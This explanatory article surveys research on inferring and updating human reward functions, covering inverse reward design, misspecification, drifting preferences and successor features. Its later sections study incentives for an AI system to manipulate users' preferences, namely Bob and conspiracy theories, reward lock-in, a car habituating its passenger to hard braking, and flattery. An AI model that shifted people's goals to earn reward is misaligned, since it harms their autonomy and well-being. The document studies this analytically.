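"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on small grid maps. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and about 5 per cent of each test map was lava. When the robot had a separate feature for each kind of terrain, inverse reward design with cautious planning reliably kept it out of lava that a robot taking its reward function literally would cross. In a second test, two sensors agreed throughout training, but lava later looked like the target on one and like grass on the other. The literal robot could mistake this lava for the target, while the cautious one preferred targets on which both sensors agreed.

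In a harder version, the robot saw only 50 raw numbers for each square, none of which directly identified lava. It still avoided lava fairly well if the written reward was a weighted sum of those numbers. All the methods did much worse if a program first classified each square as dirt, grass or target, because the program was quite likely to mistake at least one lava square for a target. The researchers picked the written rewards themselves or at random, so these tests don't show whether the formula describes real designers.

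In the two main studies of *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018), 30 people wrote reward functions for grid maps and 60 wrote them for a simulated robot arm that had to avoid a person and a vase. Each participant wrote a single reward function that worked in every training environment. They also wrote a separate one for each environment, and the system combined these using the formula above. Writing separate rewards took 51.4 per cent less time on average than writing a single one, and the combined result had 69.8 per cent less regret in new environments. Writing separate rewards helped most when each environment contained some of the relevant features but not all of them. However, participants were shown the route their rewards should produce, so they didn't have to decide what they wanted.

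A finished reward function reveals little about how its designer would choose between second-best options. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) describe a flight-booking assistant. Alice adjusts its reward until it books a $7 nonstop flight, and doesn't notice that she forgot to penalise overnight flights. Their system would ask her to choose between two reward functions, one that leads to an $8 daytime flight and one that leads to a $6 overnight flight. Her answer reveals the missing preference, even though neither flight is her favourite. In simulations, a series of such questions led to much better choices in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design. But Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't learn the weight of a feature absent from the training environment, so it wouldn't have helped with the lava.

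### Finding the situation that would teach the most

A system can get round this by choosing the environment as well. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) have it propose a new situation to the designer, who watches what his current reward does there and revises it. The system treats each revision as further evidence and proposes another situation. It picks the environment M with the highest expected information gain:

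gain(M) = H(R | rewards so far) − E[H(R | rewards so far, and the revision in M)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and E averages over the revisions the designer might make. Suppose the system assigns equal probability to the passenger accepting 1, 5 or 20 extra minutes to avoid one hard braking, which gives 1.58 bits of uncertainty. The system can show the designer simulated towns with different roads, and the designer revises the reward until the car takes the trip the passenger would want. As before, trip A takes 20 minutes with four hard brakings, B takes 25 with one, and C takes 40 with none.

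| Trips available in the town | What the revision reveals | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| B only | nothing | 0 bits |
| B and C | whether her number is 20 | 0.92 bits |
| A, B and C | her number | 1.58 bits |

He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane of a three-lane road, with two other cars and two traffic cones in varying positions. With simulated designers, the method led to significantly better rewards than choosing situations at random or choosing those with the most obstacles nearby. Some of the most useful situations looked easy, including one with a nearly empty road where the current reward still made the car crash.

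The researchers then asked 14 robotics experts to write rewards for the driving each of them preferred, over four rounds with each method. On average, rewards written with the system's proposals led to the fewest violations, such as collisions, leaving the road or stopping. The experts also rated the system's proposals as better at exposing bad driving than the proposals with the most obstacles. In several of the system's proposals, the car narrowly missed another vehicle without breaking any rules, so a search for violations would have overlooked them. All the experts worked at the researchers' institution, and a count of violations doesn't measure whether the car drove as each expert wanted.

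This approach suits designers like those in Booth and colleagues' study, whose rewards often worked only in easy layouts. If a proposed situation contains something the reward has no feature for, the designer can add that feature, and the system recalculates its estimate of what the designer meant from all the earlier rewards. But this works only if the simulator can produce the situation. The simulator in He and Dragan's study could arrange cars and cones in about 274,000 ways, none of which included a cyclist.

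### "Stay away" from what?

A person can also give an unclear instruction and show what she means. Inferring a reward from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning. It has an ambiguity of its own, since a robot that watches someone carry a mug in a wide curve can't tell whether she was avoiding the laptop, staying close to a colleague or just likes curves. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, use each source to clear up the other:

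1. A language model receives the instruction "Stay away", the path the person demonstrated, and the shortest path between the same two points.
2. It looks for an object that would explain the difference and rewrites the instruction, for example as "Stay away from the laptop".
3. It marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene matter for the new instruction. These are mainly the positions of the robot's hand and the laptop.
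4. Training fits a reward function to the demonstrations, and penalises it if its output changes when random noise is added to a number that doesn't matter.

The penalty in step 4 is safer than deleting the unmarked numbers, because the language model sometimes leaves out one that matters.

With clear instructions, the learned rewards ranked two trajectories correctly up to 15 per cent more often than rewards from an earlier method, which used language without marking what mattered. The earlier method needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to do as well. On a real robot arm, with 1,200 demonstrations from two experts, the new method's rewards led to 44.8 per cent less regret.

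The test of ambiguous instructions was narrower. It covered six preferences, to be near or far from a table, a laptop or a person, and applied only one at a time. The researchers left either the object ("Stay close") or the relation ("Table") out of each instruction. The language model found the right meaning 76.4 per cent of the time on average over five rounds. With the rewritten instructions, the method did 21.4 per cent better on new preferences than the earlier method did with the ambiguous instructions. That figure is somewhat inflated because Hwang and colleagues trained on the rewritten instructions from the most accurate round.

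In the simulations, every feature that mattered had a weight of either +1 or −1. The method can therefore work out what to avoid when the instruction is only "Stay away", but these results don't show whether it can work out how much weight to give speed relative to safety in "quickly but safely".

### What if the true goal isn't among the candidates?

Bayes' rule only spreads probability over the rewards the agent considers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that inverse reward design can't be expected to work unless one of those rewards is close to the true one. If the robot in their example recorded terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of the three would describe what Alice wants.

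An agent can at least try to detect when none of the goals it is considering matches what a person wants. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who keeps pushing a robot arm down because she wants it to carry cups close to the table. The robot has no feature for height above the table, so an ordinary learner would take her pushes as evidence about something else, such as how far to stay from her. The paper's robot also estimates how well its candidate goals explain the pushes. If none explains them well, the robot has low confidence in its interpretation and learns little from the pushes.

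Low confidence could also mean that she pushed carelessly. If the robot has many candidates, one will usually fit a single push fairly well, even if it is wrong. Bobu and colleagues say the robot would then need much more input, which no single candidate could explain, to detect the gap.

Another reply is to let the list of possible goals grow. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) have a language model write possible goals in plain language during a conversation, compare them in pairs and drop the unlikely ones. They tested the ranking step on 30 multiple-choice questions, with the right answer standing in for the true goal. When the right answer was guaranteed to be among the candidates, it always ranked first. When the model had to generate the candidates itself, accuracy fell to 33 per cent, no better than asking a model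 for the answer directly. So the hard part was thinking of the right goal. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) also uses the person's actions as evidence, and reports significantly better results than this method when the goals are open-ended.

### What if the designer doesn't behave as assumed?

The likelihood formula assumes that people write rewards that work in the training environment, which may be false. One of Booth and colleagues' experts wrote a reward under which the best policy was to drink forever, and an agent using the formula would infer that the expert wanted this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't allow for such systematic mistakes.

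Similar errors affect other ways of inferring rewards. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality did far more damage than the irrationality itself. For example, a short-sighted person may take a small reward nearby because she hasn't noticed a larger one further on. A robot that assumes she looked ahead will conclude that the larger one isn't worth much to her. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) considers a shopper who can't judge a cheaper product on its merits and buys the one in flashy packaging. A robot that doesn't know she couldn't judge the cheaper product will conclude that she likes flashy packaging. At worst, the robot moves towards the opposite of the true reward.

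How accurate does the theory have to be? Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that an arbitrarily small error in it can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. Their proof puts the error exactly on the actions that the agent happens to observe, which would be very bad luck. They also proved a more encouraging result:

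expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person

The number c is positive if people's choices respond to rewards in a regular way. Roughly, making chocolate more rewarding must never lead someone to switch from chocolate to vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that breaks this condition. But in their experiments, including one with real people's demonstrations, small errors in the model of people's choices didn't lead to large errors in the inferred reward. So the model doesn't have to be perfect, and improving it is usually worthwhile.

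### Can caution stop useful work?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the robot would go around a pot of gold just as it goes around lava, because neither was on the training map. A car that treated every unfamiliar road surface this way might never reach the office. The researchers expect that the agent will have to ask the designer about anything it is unsure of.

It doesn't have to ask everything before it starts. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, remark that nobody would want a household robot that had to learn how to paint the walls before it would bake a cake. They suggest that the agent choose each action by

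value of the action − λ × loss of future options

The second term is how much the action would reduce the agent's ability to serve the other rewards it still considers possible, and λ sets the term's weight. Because the penalty applies to single actions rather than whole plans, the agent can begin a plan and pause only before a step it can't undo. For example, a car that doesn't know whether its passenger would pay for the toll bridge can set off and ask her before the turn-off.

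Agents can also learn when to help despite their uncertainty. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trained an assistant to help a person build a structure in a Minecraft-based environment without telling the assistant what the structure was. The approach can therefore work in a fairly complex setting, but training such an assistant requires a model of how people respond to it, which raises the previous problem again.

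### What if the goal changes?

All these calculations look for one hidden goal that stays the same. Suppose that in January the passenger would spend 5 minutes to avoid one hard braking. Offered trips B and C, she chooses the 25-minute B. By June her number has risen to 20, and she chooses the 40-minute C. Both answers are correct. An agent that assumes a single number w for the whole period asks how probable the two choices are together. By the Bradley–Terry model, with one point per minute, the answers are:

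| If w had always been | Chance of choosing B in January | Chance of choosing C in June | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.995% | 0.005% | 0.005% |
| 15 | 50% | 50% | **25%** |
| 20 | 0.7% | 99.3% | 0.7% |

She was not indifferent between the two trips in either January or June, but the agent's best explanation is that she always has been and answered at random. If she chose B ten times in January and C ten times in June, the agent would be even more certain of 15.

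If the agent considers only 5 and 20, neither value explains both choices well. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe this problem in cases where two sources of information conflict because the agent has misread at least one of them. For example, a woman says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. Every possible reward then has a very low likelihood, and the result is probably "garbage". They propose falling back on a broader range of rewards, including compromises between the two, until the agent can find out more. For the passenger, the agent would treat every value from 5 to 20 as possible and ask her again. This is much better than being sure of 15, but it gives her January answer as much weight as her June one.

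The agent could instead give old evidence less weight. *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (2025) tried this with a simulated walker whose target speed changed during a run. When the agent weighted all its evidence equally, it struggled to adapt after settling on the first target. Discounting older evidence let it follow the target more closely, but with too much discounting it stayed uncertain for too long and could settle on poor behaviour. A single discount rate also applies to everything the agent has learned, so a robot that the designer warned about lava once, a year ago, would gradually forget the warning while it adapted to the designer's new preferred speed.

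Even an agent that correctly detects a change in what someone wants may not know what to do about it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a woman with health problems who tells her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. The assistant understands both requests, so better inference about what she meant won't help it decide which one to follow.

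## What should happen when the goal changes after training?

By June the passenger would accept a trip 20 minutes longer to avoid one hard braking, but her car still drives the way she liked in January. Someone or something has to notice the change and adjust the car's behaviour before it will suit her again. It may also not be obvious that the car should follow her newest wishes.

### Questions before, corrections after

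*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk et al., 2026) distinguishes mistakes caused by missing information from mistakes caused by outdated information. If the car has no record of whether she'd pay for the toll bridge, it can detect the gap and ask her. But if it has her answer from January, it has no reason to ask, and it will confidently rely on that answer even after it is out of date.

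In one model, an agent gets T requests in a row, each with one right action. A request is ambiguous if the agent's best guess would still be wrong with at least some fixed probability ε. One proven result covers the case where no request is ambiguous but the person's preferences change up to K times. An agent that never learns from corrections after it acts can have an expected number of errors proportional to T, while an agent that updates its memory after the first error following each change makes at most K errors.

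The proof uses an example much like this one. Over 100 mornings, the passenger wants the bridge until some morning and the tunnel from then on, with every switching date equally likely. Nothing the car observes before it acts depends on that date, so it can do no better than follow a schedule fixed in advance. On morning t, the bridge is wrong with probability t/100 and the tunnel with probability 1 − t/100. The best schedule therefore takes the bridge for the first half and the tunnel for the second. It still makes 25 errors on average, or T/4 over T mornings, while a car that accepts corrections makes one error.

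In the second result preferences stay fixed, but a share *a* of the requests is ambiguous. An agent that never asks makes at least εaT errors on average. If it asks k questions about each ambiguous request, each with m possible answers, the expected errors on those requests fall to at most

aT / mᵏ

An agent that uses both questions and corrections makes at most about K + aT/mᵏ errors in total. With 40 ambiguous requests and two four-way questions about each, the second term is 40/16, or 2.5 errors.

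These bounds assume that people always answer truthfully, that there is always a question that cuts the chance of error by a factor of m, and that one correction reveals the right action. The first result also assumes that the agent doesn't suspect a change. A car that knew a switch was coming would be quite unsure by the fiftieth morning, so the request would count as ambiguous and the car could ask. A car that asked once a month whether she still minded hard braking as much would catch many changes without annoying her first, though she'd have to put up with the questions. The questions may be worth it, because learning from mistakes is much more suitable for a robot that might bring the wrong drink than for a car that might misjudge a junction.

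Liang and colleagues tested the theory with simulated users. Forty asked a household robot to fetch things or put them away, and 20 shopped online. The agents, built on GPT-4o, could ask at most one question per task, and agents with a memory kept notes on each user. After a learning phase and a test without feedback, the researchers changed every user's preferences and repeated both phases.

| Success rate in tests | Household, before change | Household, after change | Shopping, before change | Shopping, after change |
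|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the household tasks, the agent that could only ask questions ended up performing worse than one with no memory, because it relied on its old notes and rarely asked questions. In the shopping tasks, the same agent improved after the change, which fits the theory less well, but it stayed well behind the agents that took corrections. For agents that could learn from corrections, asking questions added only 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points to test scores. It mainly reduced mistakes during the first learning phase.

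The simulated changes were drastic. One household user who had wanted herbal tea to help them rest when drowsy now wanted an energy drink. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that their system cannot handle mistaken corrections. If the passenger complains about slow driving on a morning when she's late, the car may overwrite a correct note.

### New weights without new training

Once the designer knows the new w, he may not have to retrain the car. For the three trips compared earlier, he only needs to have stored each trip's minutes and number of hard brakings. At w = 1, trip A scores −20 − 4 = −24 and trip B scores −25 − 1 = −26, so the car takes A. At w = 5, A scores −20 − 20 = −40 and B scores −25 − 5 = −30, so the car switches to B.

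Successor features extend this to policies that make many decisions. Instead of learning to predict one total of future reward, the agent learns to predict a separate total for each reward feature:

ψ(s, a) = E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …]

Here φ is the list of feature values at each step, and the expectation is over what happens when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the stored policy. The value of that policy under any weights w is ψ · w, so evaluating it under new weights requires only a multiplication.

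Multi-objective methods store each policy that is best for some set of weights, which here means all three trips. They would discard a 35-minute trip with one hard braking, since trip B is quicker and no rougher. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (2022) combines this way of choosing policies with successor features.

An agent can also mix its stored policies, by asking at every decision which of them promises the most from here on. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that the mixture does at least as well under the new weights as any single stored policy, as long as the stored predictions are accurate. It can do better. Divide trips A and B into halves:

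| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Trip A | 10 minutes, 3 hard brakings | 10 minutes, 1 hard braking |
| Trip B | 12 minutes, 1 hard braking | 13 minutes, none |

At w = 2, trip A scores −28 and trip B scores −27, so the car starts by driving as in trip B. At the halfway point, the rest of the drive scores −12 if the car drives as in A and −13 if it continues as in B, so it switches to A. The whole drive takes 22 minutes with two hard brakings and scores −26, better than either stored trip.

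The guarantee only compares the mixture with what the agent has stored. As *State2vec* (2019) points out, if the new task is very different from all the earlier ones, the result may be far from the best possible. When w = 20, a car that had stored only A and B would take B, which scores −45, and would never discover that C scores −40.

No choice of weights can account for something the features leave out. If the passenger starts taking calls on the way to work and wants a quiet car, the stored totals won't help because they don't include noise. The designer has to add a feature for it and run the policies again. If he kept full recordings of the drives, he might be able to estimate noise from the speed and the road surface. Averages also can't show whether the car obeys a limit such as "no more than one hard braking a day", because an average of one could mean one every day or ten on every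 tenth day.

### How fast should old answers fade?

Usually the designer doesn't know the new w and has to estimate it from answers given at different times. In the earlier example, the passenger chose the 25-minute trip B ten times in January and the 40-minute trip C ten times in June, and a method that ignored the dates settled on w = 15. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, give older comparisons less weight in the standard loss:

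L(w) = −Σ δ^(age of answer) × log P(chosen trip preferred to rejected trip)

δ lies between 0 and 1. If the age is in months, the January answers are five months old in June, and the best estimate for the passenger is 15 − 5 ln δ, which is 15.5 for δ = 0.9 and 18.5 for δ = 0.5. Her June answers show only that w is now above 15, so the exact estimate depends mostly on the δ that the designer picked.

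Son and colleagues developed the method for language models trained directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward function. They prove that its regret shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons. Standard methods achieve n^(−1/2) when preferences are stable. Halving the guaranteed limit on regret therefore takes 16 times as many comparisons instead of four times as many. The proof requires a known limit on the total drift in preferences.

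Son and colleagues simulated two kinds of drift. For sudden drift, they switched from one program that judges answers to another partway through the data. For gradual drift, they shifted survey opinions step by step, for example from American to German ones. When most preferences had flipped shortly before the present, their method predicted the current ones correctly up to 20 percentage points more often than methods that ignored dates. The advantage was around 10 points with gradual drift, and there was no loss without drift. Simply adding the date to each prompt hardly helped. In one group of tests, though, the researchers set δ using the date of the change, which a real designer might not know.

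Fading everything at one rate also erases lessons that still apply, such as a single old warning about lava. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) lets an agent forget selectively. The system picks which language model's response to show each user and tracks its confidence about different combinations of features. When a prediction's error exceeds that user's recent average, the system lowers its confidence only about the features involved in that choice. In the car example, a surprise about braking would lead to some experiments with braking but none with tolls.

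They tested it on ratings that 1,500 people had given to responses from 21 language models, with simulated changes to some of the preferences. It scored 3 to 10 points higher than methods that forget uniformly, and 4 points higher than always picking the response that looked best. A model that never updated scored 48.0, worse than the 53.7 from choosing at random. When preferences were stable, the system did about as well as always picking the response that looked best. A single careless rating can trigger forgetting, but the agent only explores a little more as a result, which does less harm than overwriting a correct note.

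### Adapting from a few recent choices

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, train a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on choices made by many different people. Given a few choices from someone new, the transformer predicts her next one without further training. A passenger whose goal has changed is effectively a new person to this model, provided the designer gives it only her recent choices.

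They prove that choices alone aren't enough for a simple version of the transformer, even with unlimited data. It summarises the choices by averaging them, and the average barely distinguishes a strong preference from an extremely strong one. Between trips B and C, a passenger with w = 20 picks C 99.3 per cent of the time, and one with w = 40 picks it practically always. Their remedy is to record how long people take to answer, since people tend to decide faster when they feel strongly. In a standard model of decision-making,

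difference in return = ½ × average choice / average response time

where a choice counts as +1 for one option and −1 for the other. The passenger with w = 40 prefers C by 25 points instead of 5, and according to this model she answers about five times as fast.

In simulations with GPT-2, response times raised the model's accuracy for people unlike those in its training data from 69 to 88 per cent. The effect was smaller in a test on 42 real people who had chosen between pairs of foods. With 16 example choices from an unfamiliar group, response times raised accuracy from 63 to 71 per cent.

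The proof concerns one simplified transformer, so it doesn't show that choices can never reveal a changed goal. Questions near the point where the passenger would change her mind still narrow down w, as the earlier halvings did. The theory of response times averages them over several people with identical preferences, but a single passenger may answer slowly because her phone rang. Sun and colleagues tested adaptation to new people, not to the same people before and after a change.

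### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Every method so far has treated the newest goal as the right one. Keswani and colleagues argue that whether it is right depends on why the goal changed. If people's later answers reflect better-formed preferences, an AI system should follow them, but a designer might reasonably ignore a change caused by people no longer considering all the information. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds a harder case, in which someone's well-informed preferences change through drift, her own decision or a transformative experience, and neither her old goal nor her new one is a mistake.

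The agent may also have caused the change. To study this, Carroll and colleagues extend the usual model of reinforcement learning, called a Markov decision process, which has only one reward function. Their dynamic reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) adds the person's state of mind, θ, and has a reward function for every θ:

- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a leads to the new state s′ and the new state of mind θ′
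- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step as judged by someone in state of mind θ

An action can therefore change the person as well as the world, and different versions of the person can give the same step different rewards. Treating θ as part of the state doesn't help, because someone still has to decide which version's judgement counts.

In their main example, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob at first gives −100 for each time it shows them. After seeing them once he becomes a conspiracy theorist and gives +100. If the system stops, he returns to his original state of mind. Taking doing nothing as worth 0 to the original Bob, the totals over ten steps are:

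| Whose judgement counts | Always show them | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | **800** | 0 |
| Bob as he was at the start | −1,000 | **0** |
| Bob as he is at the end | **1,000** | 0 |

The first row is −100 for one step and +100 for the other nine. From the third step onwards, therefore, a system that maximises reward as Bob feels it at each moment earns more by changing him.

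Using Bob's initial reward function seems to solve the problem only because he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when training starts, the best policy is to keep him one, and to draw him back if he recovers. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Regular retraining may not undo it, because Bob will give the same answer when the designer asks him again what he wants.

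A car could have a similar incentive. At w = 5, trip B scores −30 and trip A, with its four hard brakings, scores −40. Suppose five A trips would get the passenger so used to hard braking that w fell to 1. The car would lose 50 points by choosing A over B on those trips, but every later A trip would score −24, which is 6 more than B scored before. Nine later trips would more than make up the loss, so if training counts her satisfaction over 14 trips or more, the car scores higher by getting her used to hard braking. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) suggests that less diverse preferences may be easier to satisfy, which would give a system with many users an incentive to make them more alike.

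Training that looked only ten trips ahead would remove this incentive. But Carroll and colleagues show that shortening the horizon doesn't always help, since a short horizon can also leave out the harm that influence causes later. A recommender system that considers only the next click will choose misleading headlines, even though users later lose trust in it. They also prove that a long horizon can create an incentive to change the reward function, in a simplified case with two reward functions and a change that can't be undone. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best possible average without it, the best policy over a long enough horizon always includes the change.

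### Eight ways to choose whose judgement counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | the person at each moment | pays the agent to make her easier to please |
| Final reward | the person at the end | pays even more for influence, as earlier versions have no say |
| Initial reward | the person at the start | locks her in, and can still push her to change |
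| Natural shifts | the person as she would have become without the agent | gives up on helping her improve beyond that, and can still push her to change |
| Constrained real-time | the person at each moment, but the agent must leave her development as it would have been without it | may allow little except doing nothing |
| Myopic | the person now, looking one step ahead | rewards misleading headlines and makes the agent less capable |
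| Privileged reward | one version that somebody has picked as the right one | somebody has to pick, and the agent can still push her away from that version |
| ParetoUD | every version she could become | may allow only doing nothing |

Even an agent that serves someone's initial goal can push him to change. The paper's example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life. An agent that maximises his initial reward talks him into becoming a poet and keeps him at it even after he comes to hate it.

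Systems already use some of these objectives, usually without anyone having chosen them. Recommender systems that learn from clicks approximate real-time reward. Language models learn from people's ratings of finished answers, which is close to final reward, and Carroll and colleagues suggest this may help explain why models flatter their users. Son and colleagues place their method between two rows of the table because it privileges present preferences during training, but people keep using the finished model after their preferences change.

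ParetoUD, short for Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable, is the most cautious of the eight. A policy qualifies only if every possible version of the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing:

J_θ(π) ≥ J_θ(doing nothing), for every θ

Among the qualifying policies, the agent picks one that can't be made better for any version without being made worse for another. The rule can work well when the versions mostly agree. Suppose the passenger currently drives herself, which takes 30 minutes with two hard brakings, and her w could be anywhere from 1 to 20. Trip B is shorter and smoother than her own driving, so it qualifies whatever w is. Trip A fails at w = 20, where it scores −100 and her own driving scores −70. Trip C fails at w = 1, where it scores −40 and her driving scores −32. The car therefore takes B. In Bob's case, doing nothing is the only policy that qualifies.

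The mathematics can't determine which objective is right, because the same numbers can describe very different situations. If the system coaxes Bob into exercise, which he hates at first and then loves, his rewards could match the table exactly, yet many people would call the influence good. Carroll and colleagues also gave the agent complete knowledge of every reward function and of how Bob changes, so better methods for learning what people want wouldn't remove the need to choose an objective.

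### Is acceptable help enough?

Carroll and colleagues leave open the possibility that an AI system might make acceptable trade-offs when helping people whose goals change. People give this kind of help all the time, in ways that others find acceptable, without any theory of what would be best. Societies also hold elections even though theorists have proved that no way of combining votes meets every reasonable demand.

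That is a fair reply to anyone who insists on a perfect objective before building anything, but it doesn't provide a test for what is acceptable. A friend who encourages someone to take up poetry also faces pressures that a trained system lacks, such as guilt if it goes badly. Commercial systems face less helpful pressures, and Carroll and colleagues warn that companies' economic incentives will often conflict with users' well-being.

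In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) try to specify more fully which influence is acceptable. They think that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing in real situations and that some influence is unavoidable. Their agent maximises an estimate of the person's well-being, subject to limits on how it may change her. One caps the total conflict between her short-term wants, goals, identity and values over the whole interaction. Another caps how dissatisfied she would be when looking back at the end. They also want a limit on how far the agent may shift what she wants or believes.

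The second limit has the same weakness as final reward, since Bob the conspiracy theorist would be satisfied in hindsight. Limiting the size of the shift could protect him, but a strict limit might also rule out the exercise coach. Someone would have to set the tolerance for each limit, and the paper is a formal sketch without experiments.

The first limit is more useful in the case of Alice, who told her assistant to refuse requests for unhealthy food and later ordered some. Kanwal and Tran suggest that systems can reduce such conflicts by helping people deliberate, so the assistant could ask whether she has given up on her health goal or is just hungry. If she says she has given it up, the assistant still has to decide whether her earlier instruction binds her.
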